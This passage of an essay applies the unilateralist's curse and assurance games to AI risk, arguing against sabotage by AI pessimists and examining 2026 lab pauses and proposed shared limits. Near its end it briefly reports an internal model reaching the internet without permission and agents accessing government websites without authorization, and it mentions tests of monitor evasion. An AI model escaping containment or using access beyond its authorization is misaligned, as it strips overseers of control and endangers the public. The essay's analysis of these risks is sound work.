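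Raising the threshold works better. If each of the ten refused to act on an estimate below about 97.6 percent, the group's chance of a mistaken act would return to 9 percent, the same as for one person using the original threshold. The higher threshold would rarely prevent a justified act. If L were really 97 percent, each of the ten would still act about 40 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one did so would be above 99 percent. That holds only if all ten could really carry out the act. If only one person can, no one else can make up for their caution, and the curse is no reason for them to hold back.

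Real estimates vary far more than in this example. If the answers to the AI Impacts survey formed a bell curve in log odds, with the median and spread given earlier, the standard deviation would be about 2.6, and about 3 percent of respondents would give estimates above 93.75 percent. Most of them could not perform a drastic act, but 3 percent of a field of thousands is at least dozens of people.

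The same selection affects every other estimate behind the decision. Whoever acts has probably also overestimated the chance that the act will save a doomed world and underestimated the chance that it will ruin one that could have been saved. The digital minds essay adds that people tend to like their own plans too much, and that someone who often misjudges plans is likely to carry them out badly too.

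Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a related effect among AI developers. In Tan's model, a developer who believes its system is safer than its rival's has an extra motive to deploy first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If the developer puts that loss at 1,000 units and thinks its own system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe, the extra motive is worth 100 units, and doubling the loss doubles the motive. The developer who most fears catastrophe and most trusts its own safety work therefore has the strongest reason to deploy first. Tan presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different because it doesn't require random errors, though it leads much the same kind of actor to move first.

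People don't seem to correct for the curse instinctively. For *It Only Takes One* (2024), Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. The participants shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could impose a risky event on everyone. They usually imposed it too often.

In one of the experiments, a group opened box A unless at least one member insisted on box B. Only one box held a prize, and each member received a private hint that was between 51 and 100 percent reliable. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava built a simulation from the results. For a one-cent prize, simulated players in a group of three insist on box B, on average, once a hint is about 76 percent reliable, which is close to the best threshold for a group of that size. In a group of fifty, the best threshold is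 about 97 percent, but the players' threshold rises only to about 77 percent. A one-dollar prize raises the players' threshold by about four percentage points.

However, Lewis and colleagues also found that people were more careful when only a few of them could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome. This is somewhat reassuring, since drastic acts in AI may well meet both conditions. But hopelessness could weaken this caution, because someone who expects everyone to die anyway has less reason to worry about being responsible.

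### When a community shares its errors

The formula assumes that each person's error is independent, but many people who worry about AI have learned from the same writers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to enter the field. It also describes a tight circle of donors who pay for much of the training, and researchers who share offices, friends and an online forum. One of those donors is also Transformer's main funder. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes forecasting as one of the ways the community develops and spreads its ideas. Its members' estimates of the probability of doom are therefore unlikely to be independent.

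Shared error reduces the number of independent chances to go wrong. If all ten people in the example made exactly the same error, the chance of a mistaken act would fall from 62 percent to 9 percent. But if that error were large, all ten would favor the act, and asking a colleague for a second opinion would not reveal the mistake.

Most communities fall somewhere in between, with members who share a bias but still vary around it. Suppose a persuasive but mistaken argument has raised everyone's estimate, while the evidence still supports 80 percent and individual errors vary as before.

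| Typical estimate in the group | One person favors the act | At least one of ten favors it | Six or more of ten favor it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (no common bias) | 9% | 62% | about 0.01% |
| 90% | 30% | 97% | 5% |
| 95% | 59% | over 99.9% | 62% |

A majority vote almost always stops the act when there is no common bias, but is more likely than not to approve it once the bias has pushed the typical estimate to 95 percent. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, calls systematic bias across a community "a different, and harder, problem" than the curse. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

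The natural correction is to ask people with a different background in the subject. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers were about a tenth of the sample, and most had come through a single fellowship program in Cambridge, so their agreement with one another may reflect a shared background.

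A pessimist can reply that the outsiders haven't studied the question, and Field's results partly support this. Of the experts surveyed, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as keeping themselves running. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. It isn't clear whether familiarity leads to worry, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

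The most useful outsider is someone who knows the pessimists' arguments well and still disagrees, like the generalists in the forecasting tournament described earlier. Such people may be wrong, but if hardly anyone outside one community estimates 95 percent, the number of people inside it who do adds little evidence for that estimate.

### Remedies for someone who distrusts the group

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people can follow the principle of conformity by talking the matter over, discounting their own estimates or leaving the decision to the group. All of these are harder for a pessimist who thinks the group is the problem.

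Talking helps most when people's errors are independent. Suppose one of ten people puts L at 96 percent and the other nine put it at 80 percent. If they consider one another equally reliable and average their log odds, they arrive at about 83 percent, far below the threshold for the act. Criticism also helps. In the digital minds essay's example, ten organizations each have a 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmful plan, so the chance that all ten get it right is only about 35 percent. If internal and outside critics cut each organization's error rate to 3 percent, that chance rises to about 74 percent.

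A would-be saboteur can't get much of this benefit. Describing the plan to a wide range of people would probably expose it, so the saboteur can consult only trusted sympathizers, who are most likely to share the error. Someone who proposes a treaty, even one that governments would enforce militarily, can publish the proposal and invite criticism.

A pessimist can discount their own estimate without consulting anyone. A sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth, because winning the auction means that everyone else thought it was worth less. Similarly, a pessimist can ask how good the drastic act is likely to be if they are the only one of many who favors it. The digital minds essay also applies this to timing. If someone is about to act years before anyone else would have, that is some evidence that they are acting too early.

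This reasoning works only if other people's restraint is evidence about the act. The pessimist may say that colleagues hold back because they own shares in AI companies, fear for their careers or can't bear to think about extinction. That is surely true of some people, but the bias would have to be large to change the conclusion. In the example above, for the pooled estimate to reach 93.75 percent, the pessimist at 96 percent would have to believe that all nine colleagues had understated the odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 3.6. The pessimist would also need evidence of this bias other than the colleagues' disagreement.

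Bostrom and colleagues' remaining suggestion is to "comply in action, defy in thought," meaning that a person can go on thinking and saying that the group is wrong while leaving the decision to it. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the extra tendency to act, because the decision would depend on one ordinary judgment instead of the most favorable of many. More practical rules are to obey existing laws and institutions, to hold a majority vote or, where no vote is possible, to act only if a majority would probably approve. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

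The pessimist will want to know which group gets to decide, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that this is difficult. If only those able to act can vote, the vote excludes people who never acquired the means because they thought the project was a bad idea, as well as the people who would have to live with the results. A vote among the leading AI companies, for example, would exclude researchers who refused to work for them. A wider vote could include these people, but it wouldn't help the saboteur, who can hardly expect the general public to approve of secret sabotage. If everyone instead follows national law, the most permissive country may end up deciding for the rest.

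Nearly everyone who is about to act alone thinks the group is mistaken, and so may see no reason to defer to it. A rule that excuses people from deferring whenever they distrust the group would therefore stop almost nobody. In the example where L is really 80 percent, every person who would act is wrong, and each believes they have seen something the others missed.

Two other measures don't depend on trust. One is bargaining, which the digital minds essay recommends. For example, an employee who is ready to leak a company's secrets might accept an independent safety audit instead. The other is to limit how many people are able to act, which Baldava describes as one of the main interventions that Lewis and colleagues suggest. Better security at AI laboratories would help by making it harder for any one employee to steal or release a dangerous system.

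### Whether rational people escape the curse

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* accepts the mathematics of the original model but objects that the people in it are irrational, because they act on their own impressions without considering what others' silence means. In its main example, a group of scientists must decide whether to publish a discovery that might help someone build a weapon. Publishing is equally likely to be good or bad, and each scientist's private impression is right 75 percent of the time.

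Suppose one of fifteen scientists has a favorable impression of publishing. If a colleague is going to publish anyway, her choice makes no difference, so she should consider only the case in which the other fourteen stay silent. If they are simply following their impressions, all fourteen must have unfavorable ones. Given those and her own favorable one, the chance that publishing is good is less than one in a million, so she should stay silent too. But the others can reason in the same way. If they all stay silent regardless of what they think, she learns nothing from their silence, so she is back to following her own impression and should publish.

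If all the scientists follow the same rule, the only stable one is to act on a favorable impression some of the time. With fifteen scientists, each should act on a favorable impression about 15 percent of the time. If publishing is bad, the chance that somebody publishes is then about 43 percent, compared with about 99 percent if they all always followed their impressions.

Rational scientists therefore partly escape the curse, but they still do badly. By the same formulas, a discovery that should be published goes unpublished about 18 percent of the time, which makes the overall chance of a mistake about 30 percent. A single scientist chosen at random to decide for everyone would be wrong only 25 percent of the time, and a majority vote less than 2 percent. According to the essay, the group would do far better to collaborate.

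Like the scientist, a pessimist can ask why others haven't acted. A successful pivotal act or a wrecked laboratory would be hard to miss, so the pessimist can at least partly tell whether anyone has. If others with the same fears and means have all held back, that is evidence against acting, though it is weak if very few people had the means.

People probably won't reason this way without prompting. The essay cites research showing that firms were impressively rational bidders in federal auctions, but firms can learn from one auction to the next. People can't learn from repeated experience of human extinction, and the experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest that people usually act too readily when a choice is unfamiliar.

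### The Pentagon Papers and other good unilateral acts

Some people were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle. They also concede that following the principle throughout history might not have made the world better, because dissidents and mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress.

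*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes that concession much further. Its examples of good unilateralists include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of losing funding or going to prison, and that a general principle of conformity would add to that pressure and slow progress in most fields. In its view, anyone who wants to stop an action should explain the specific harm it would do.

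That is a good argument against applying the principle everywhere, which Bostrom and colleagues don't do. They think it is decisive only where the curse pushes people toward action more strongly than other pressures hold them back. They also suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

The famous cases also fit the model poorly, because the model assumes that everyone has the same goal and disagrees only about whether the action serves it. A reader of the essay pointed out that many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's goals, so their opposition was no evidence that she had miscalculated. A pessimist can make a similar argument about AI executives, who profit from the technology, but it is much harder to make about people like Yudkowsky, who fear extinction as much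 as the pessimist does and still oppose sabotage.

Ellsberg also gave the public information and let them decide what to do about it, whereas someone who destroys a laboratory decides for everyone. A leak can still do lasting damage. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. An employee who reveals that an AI company ignored its own safety tests is acting more like Ellsberg, while one who puts a dangerous system itself on the internet is acting more like the magazine.

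The essay's list also includes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when a warning system reported an American missile attack. He is an odd example for a defender of drastic action, because he doubted the system and treated the warning as a false alarm.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a closer match for the AI pessimist. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which Bostrom and colleagues say set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the American-led Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision to confide in colleagues was a mistake. The case does show how fear of losing everything can lead a conscientious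 person to act on an estimate they later reject.

Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) agrees with the theory but argues that society often manages the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. Society also benefits when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, as with small risks of enormous harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three categories.

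Armstrong's advice is mainly for people who develop risky technology, so it applies first to AI companies, but it applies equally to people who would sabotage them. No institution reviews a secret sabotage plan before someone carries it out, and none can reverse its effects on a treaty or public trust afterwards.

### When one person can block a good plan

When a good plan needs everyone's cooperation, the person who most underrates it decides whether it goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he has to stay. By the same arithmetic as before, if ten countries must all ratify a good treaty, and each has a 9 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is about 61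 percent.

Davis uses the reverse case to argue against people who cite the curse as a reason for censorship. If any one of several reviewers can block a blog post because it seems dangerous, the most alarmed reviewer decides for everyone, just as the least alarmed author would if no one reviewed posts. A vote among the reviewers would guard against both mistakes.

Pessimists about AI can make the mistake of acting alone or of blocking joint action. A low opinion of cooperative measures makes sabotage look attractive, and it also makes a modest agreement between companies look worthless. Someone who believes that only a complete halt would save anyone may refuse to support such an agreement, and if it needs every signature, that refusal blocks it.

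The curse therefore doesn't always favor inaction, and it counts against AI companies at least as much as against the people who want to stop them, because releasing a dangerous system is itself a unilateral act. Suppose five companies could each release such a system, and the values match Bostrom and colleagues' example, in which the action's true value is −1 and the errors in each estimate have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one company wrongly judges the release worthwhile is about 58 percent. A pessimist can rightly object that the most optimistic company is deciding for the whole world, but letting the most pessimistic opponent decide instead would still make the outcome depend on one extreme estimate. A binding decision by many governments, none with a veto, would protect against both.

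Until such a decision exists, each company must choose for itself. Its directors may understand the curse and still see no point in holding back, because they expect a rival to go ahead regardless.

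## Abandoning restraint because others are expected to race

A company that keeps building dangerous AI because it expects its rivals to do the same is using a less dramatic form of the argument from hopelessness. The decision hurts no one immediately, and it may break only the company's own promise. Governments reason the same way about other countries.

The reasoning depends on predicting what other people will do, and they are making the same kind of prediction. Game theorists call the situation an assurance game if each player does best by holding back when enough others do too, but does badly by holding back alone.

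### Two labs that both want to survive

Suppose there are only two labs, and both care about nothing except humanity's survival. The table gives invented figures for the chance of survival.

| | The other lab holds back | The other lab races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This lab holds back | 40% | 5% |
| This lab races | 5% | 10% |

The chance is lowest when exactly one lab races. The idea is that the careful lab falls behind and loses influence, so the less careful one sets the standard for everybody.

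Let q be the chance that the other lab holds back. Then:

survival if this lab holds back = 0.40q + 0.05(1 − q)

survival if this lab races = 0.05q + 0.10(1 − q)

Holding back is better whenever q, the probability that the other lab also holds back, is above 12.5 percent. The threshold is this low because holding back gains 35 percentage points if the other lab does the same and loses only 5 if it doesn't.

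If each lab puts q, the chance that the other holds back, at 10 percent, holding back seems to offer an 8.5 percent chance of survival and racing 9.5 percent. Both labs race, and the chance of survival is 10 percent. If each puts q at 20 percent, holding back seems to offer 12 percent and racing 9 percent, so both hold back and the chance of survival is 40 percent. The technology is the same in both cases, but at 10 percent each lab races because it expects the other to, and so makes the other's pessimism correct.

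A director at one of the racing labs can then truthfully say that the rival is racing and that ninety worlds in a hundred are lost. But the director is counting as lost thirty worlds that mutual restraint would have saved.

Pessimism about the technology does not by itself favor racing, because the threshold would still be 12.5 percent if every figure in the table were a tenth as large. A lab can fall below that threshold only if it is pessimistic about the other lab.

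The familiar excuse that "our restraint saves nothing" is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose the chance of survival is 10 percent whether one lab races or both do, and 40 percent if neither does. Holding back would not change the odds if the rival raced, and would raise them from 10 to 40 percent if the rival also held back. To justify racing for humanity's sake, a company has to show that holding back alone makes things worse.

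Real companies also want to win. If a lab values being the sole leader as much as a 30-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival, it should hold back only if q is above 50 percent. If it values the lead at more than 35 points, it will race even when it is certain that the other lab won't, so reassurance about the other lab can't change its decision. Such a lab is racing because it wants the lead, though it may still talk about its rivals' recklessness.

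Extra competitors also make assurance harder. If there are five labs and one racing is enough to undermine the others' restraint, each lab needs a better than 12.5 percent chance that all four others will hold back. If their decisions are independent, each rival must be about 59 percent likely to hold back.

### What could change the prediction

A lab doesn't have to guess whether a rival is racing if it can check. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the same article,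 Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution cautioned that until the companies settle and publish their terms, they will still control what the auditors do.

An earlier review shows both the value and the limits of such access. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview its staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. A company would be unlikely to publicize this finding by choice while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. But Anthropic redacted much of the report, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

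A visible pause is weaker evidence than an inspection, but it can be enough. Suppose a lab puts the chance that its rival is willing to hold back at 10 percent, and the rival then stops a major training run. If a willing company would pause 80 percent of the time and an unwilling one 20 percent, the chance that the rival is willing rises to about 31 percent, well above the threshold. If unwilling companies would also pause 70 percent of the time, perhaps because pausing sets them back little and looks good, the chance rises only to about 11 percent. A pause is therefore stronger evidence of willingness when an unwilling company would be less likely to pause.

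Pausing is also less risky if the lab can change its mind. Suppose a lab stops for a few weeks and starts again if its rival is still racing, and that this delay would cut humanity's chance of survival from 10 percent to 9. If the rival does respond, both keep holding back and the chance is 40 percent. The pause is then worth trying if q is above about 3 percent. Someone too pessimistic to quit the race for good may still have reason to stop briefly.

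A lab can go further by making a conditional commitment to stop when its rival stops. If each lab can check on the other, neither has to risk being the only one to hold back. The rival then has a 40 percent chance of survival if it stops and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't, so it will stop if it wants to survive. The two labs still need to agree on a date and on what counts as stopping.

Defection means racing even when other companies hold back, or breaking a promise while they keep theirs. "We'll stop if the others do" is a different policy, but the two look the same to outsiders as long as everyone is racing. Saying only that it would slow down if the world were different doesn't commit a company to anything. A company that sincerely intends to stop if others do can be expected to name a condition its rivals could meet, let outsiders check its conduct, and support laws that would bind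 it.

Racing is sometimes the better response. If a lab has good evidence that its rival will race whatever happens, and good reason to think that its own presence makes the outcome safer, then racing doubles the chance of survival in the example, from 5 percent to 10. The lab should still look for ways to change its rival's mind, because survival would be four times as likely if both held back.

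### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he understood that it could lead to a weapon. But German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom, and Szilárd came to fear that they would give Hitler a bomb. In August 1939 he helped write a letter that warned President Roosevelt of the danger and urged American work on chain reactions, and Albert Einstein signed it. Roosevelt approved a bomb program in October 1941.

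In June 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale atomic bomb program. Their physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German arms factories needed the materials and workers. The first American chain reaction came that December, and Germany was out of the race for most of the Manhattan Project's existence.

Szilárd's fear was reasonable in 1939, because he could not have known what Germany would decide three years later. If Germany had decided the other way, people would now remember the letter as foresight. Continuing the project after the evidence had changed is harder to excuse.

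Joseph Rotblat joined the work at Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. When he saw how long it was taking even the Americans, he came to think this fear was groundless. By late 1944 it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project, so Rotblat asked to leave. Many colleagues had given the same reason for joining, but very few left. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, wrote in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* that Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on learning that the German project had ended, and that officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why he was leaving.

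People who join a race reluctantly may keep racing after their reason for joining has disappeared, because by then they have spent years on the work and their careers and colleagues are tied to it. An AI company that says it is racing only because of its rivals should be able to say what evidence would make it stop, and who in the company is looking for it.

### The missile gap

Ellsberg had made a similar mistake himself. In the late 1950s he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, where analysts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviets might have several hundred by 1959 and thousands in the 1960s. A force that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem, and he and a young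 colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

A new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted of turning out missiles like sausages, but he had never ordered the crash program that the Americans thought they were racing against.

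This error was more avoidable than Szilárd's, because American army and navy officials had doubted the gap and the government had sidelined them. The government also classified the corrected estimate above top secret, so few of the people working on the problem could learn that the gap didn't exist. The American buildup continued despite the correction.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, used both episodes in 2022 to ask whether people worried about AI might one day sprint to beat a rival who wasn't racing. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Belfield and a co-author accept that some sprints are justified and recommend gathering a lot of intelligence and assessing it soberly. They borrow the term "suboptimal arming" from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who uses it for a buildup that is "poorly matched" to the dangers a state faces, according to a summary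 titled *why policymakers should beware claims of new arms races*.

These two cases were chosen because the fear was false, so they can't show how often such fears are false. Governments can also underestimate their rivals. After World War II, American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years.

The history of biological weapons shows that one country's restraint may not convince its rivals. President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons, and the country destroyed them. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The American restraint was real, but the treaty both countries signed in 1972 had no inspections that could have proved it.

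The comparison with AI has an important limit. The leading AI companies release powerful models every few months, so each can see that its competitors are real. But it doesn't know whether they would stop if they were sure the others would too.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities.

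Anthropic's explanation closely matches the bottom-heavy table above. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports its argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible companies would also lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that Anthropic also said no single company could contain the highest levels of risk. Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on risk.

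This is at least the right kind of argument, because Anthropic claims that a lone pause would be harmful, not merely useless. But the claim is uncertain, because a careful company that drops out leaves the field to others and also stops pushing them to go faster. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that being ahead helps Anthropic pull others toward good practices but concedes that it "also accelerates the field". If the second effect is large enough, a lone pause would improve the chance of survival and the case for dropping the promise would fail. Anthropic has offered no measurement of either effect, and it would be very difficult to produce one.

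The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the stronger version of this objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it leads others to race too, and that the good practices it spreads are nowhere near enough to compensate.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the main change in the new policy is that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. This is a kind of conditional restraint rather than plain defection, since Anthropic would hold back for as long as everyone else did. But the condition fails as soon as a single competitor releases such a model, so the least careful company can free all the others from their restraint.

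Changing the policy also did harm, whether or not the old one was wise. Mowshowitz thinks people had relied on the promise, and that breaking it made later trust harder, both between companies and between companies and governments. If the company best known for caution won't promise to stop, its rivals have less reason to expect restraint from anybody. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly. A company that kept the promise on paper and secretly broke it would have done more damage when people found out, because nobody could then have believed its next promise.

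Many others criticized the change more harshly. Mowshowitz notes that almost all mainstream coverage said Anthropic was abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, and that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. METR later found that Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei called for a slowdown, which gives such critics another argument.

Anthropic can answer that, in an assurance game, it is coherent to want everyone to slow down while refusing to do it alone. A person can hold that position sincerely, but it is also convenient for a company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Even granting that the concern is genuine, Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic can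 answer this suspicion only by working to bring about a general slowdown, and by the autumn it had begun to do more.

### Companies that paused anyway

OpenAI paused some of its most important work twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company acted after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. Stricter security caused significant costs and delays.

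The second pause came in September, after an internal model got onto the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

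These pauses are evidence against the belief that no leading company will stop unless all do. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back for long, because both followed failures in its own laboratories, and even a company that cared only about winning might stop to fix systems that kept breaking out. Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), but no joint pause followed.

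On November 30 Anthropic announced that it too would delay, and would not begin pretraining its next model (teaching it to predict text) until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). By the reasoning above, the delay is therefore a somewhat better signal than a pause forced by an accident, although a few weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that has doubled its speed in a year.

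Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A conditional cooperator would propose waiting briefly on its own and much longer if everyone else had to wait too.

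In the November essay, Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, citing AI's great benefits and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This promise is stronger than the February policy in one respect, because it applies whatever competitors do. But it relies entirely on Anthropic's own judgment of whether AI can be built safely, and outsiders can't check when that judgment has changed.

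### Limits that everyone would share

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). They asked other companies to make the same commitment.

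The main argument for shared safety standards is that they would let a cautious company slow down without falling behind. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

They suggested perplexity as a yardstick, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's figures eight days earlier, even though they help competitors see where it stands. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), developers would promise not to cross a common limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough, for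 example by finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Claude's figures in return, but he argued that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing how well the underlying system predicts text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of three OpenAI models on pretraining loss, which is perplexity on a different scale:

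| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that companies would find ways to game the measure and might turn to even more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue high scores if its designers are careless.

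He would rather combine checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, independent auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before anyone uses a new model to build its successor.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Pachocki had already listed several of these weaknesses and OpenAI never proposed using perplexity alone. But Kaplan's objection matters for assurance. If a company can stay under the limit and still race, its rivals learn very little about whether it is racing from seeing it comply. A broader set of checks is harder to cheat, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a company has exceeded the limit.

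OpenAI's proposal has larger gaps. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Amodei's plan relies on law rather than voluntary limits, so it can bind companies that would never volunteer. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release.

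Some critics object to any deal among the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Amodei that a small group of commercially aligned firms shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive regulation would crush smaller competitors. These are fair warnings about who would profit, but they don't show that racing is safer. Having a public body enforce a limit on only the most powerful models would address much of the concern.

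Governments face a similar problem. President Trump answered the September call for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). That description had some basis, since Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking it to cooperate on safety. This may be sensible policy, but it is a poor way to convince a rival that restraint will be mutual.

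Amodei's more modest suggestion is that both countries slow from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He thinks this would give up relatively little strategic advantage and might improve safety a great deal. In the two-lab example's terms, a country loses less if the other cheats, so each needs less confidence in the other before it can risk slowing down.

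## Whether expecting extinction justifies violence

Critics of the AI safety movement use the argument from hopelessness against it. They say that people who really believed AI was about to kill everyone would be attacking laboratories and executives. Almost no one in the movement does this, so the critics conclude that its members either don't mean what they say or haven't yet acted on what their beliefs imply. An essay from April 2026 makes the charge in its title, *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*. "Doomerism" is a mocking name for the belief that AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Similar essays appeared the same month, after a man who feared human extinction allegedly tried to kill the chief executive of OpenAI.

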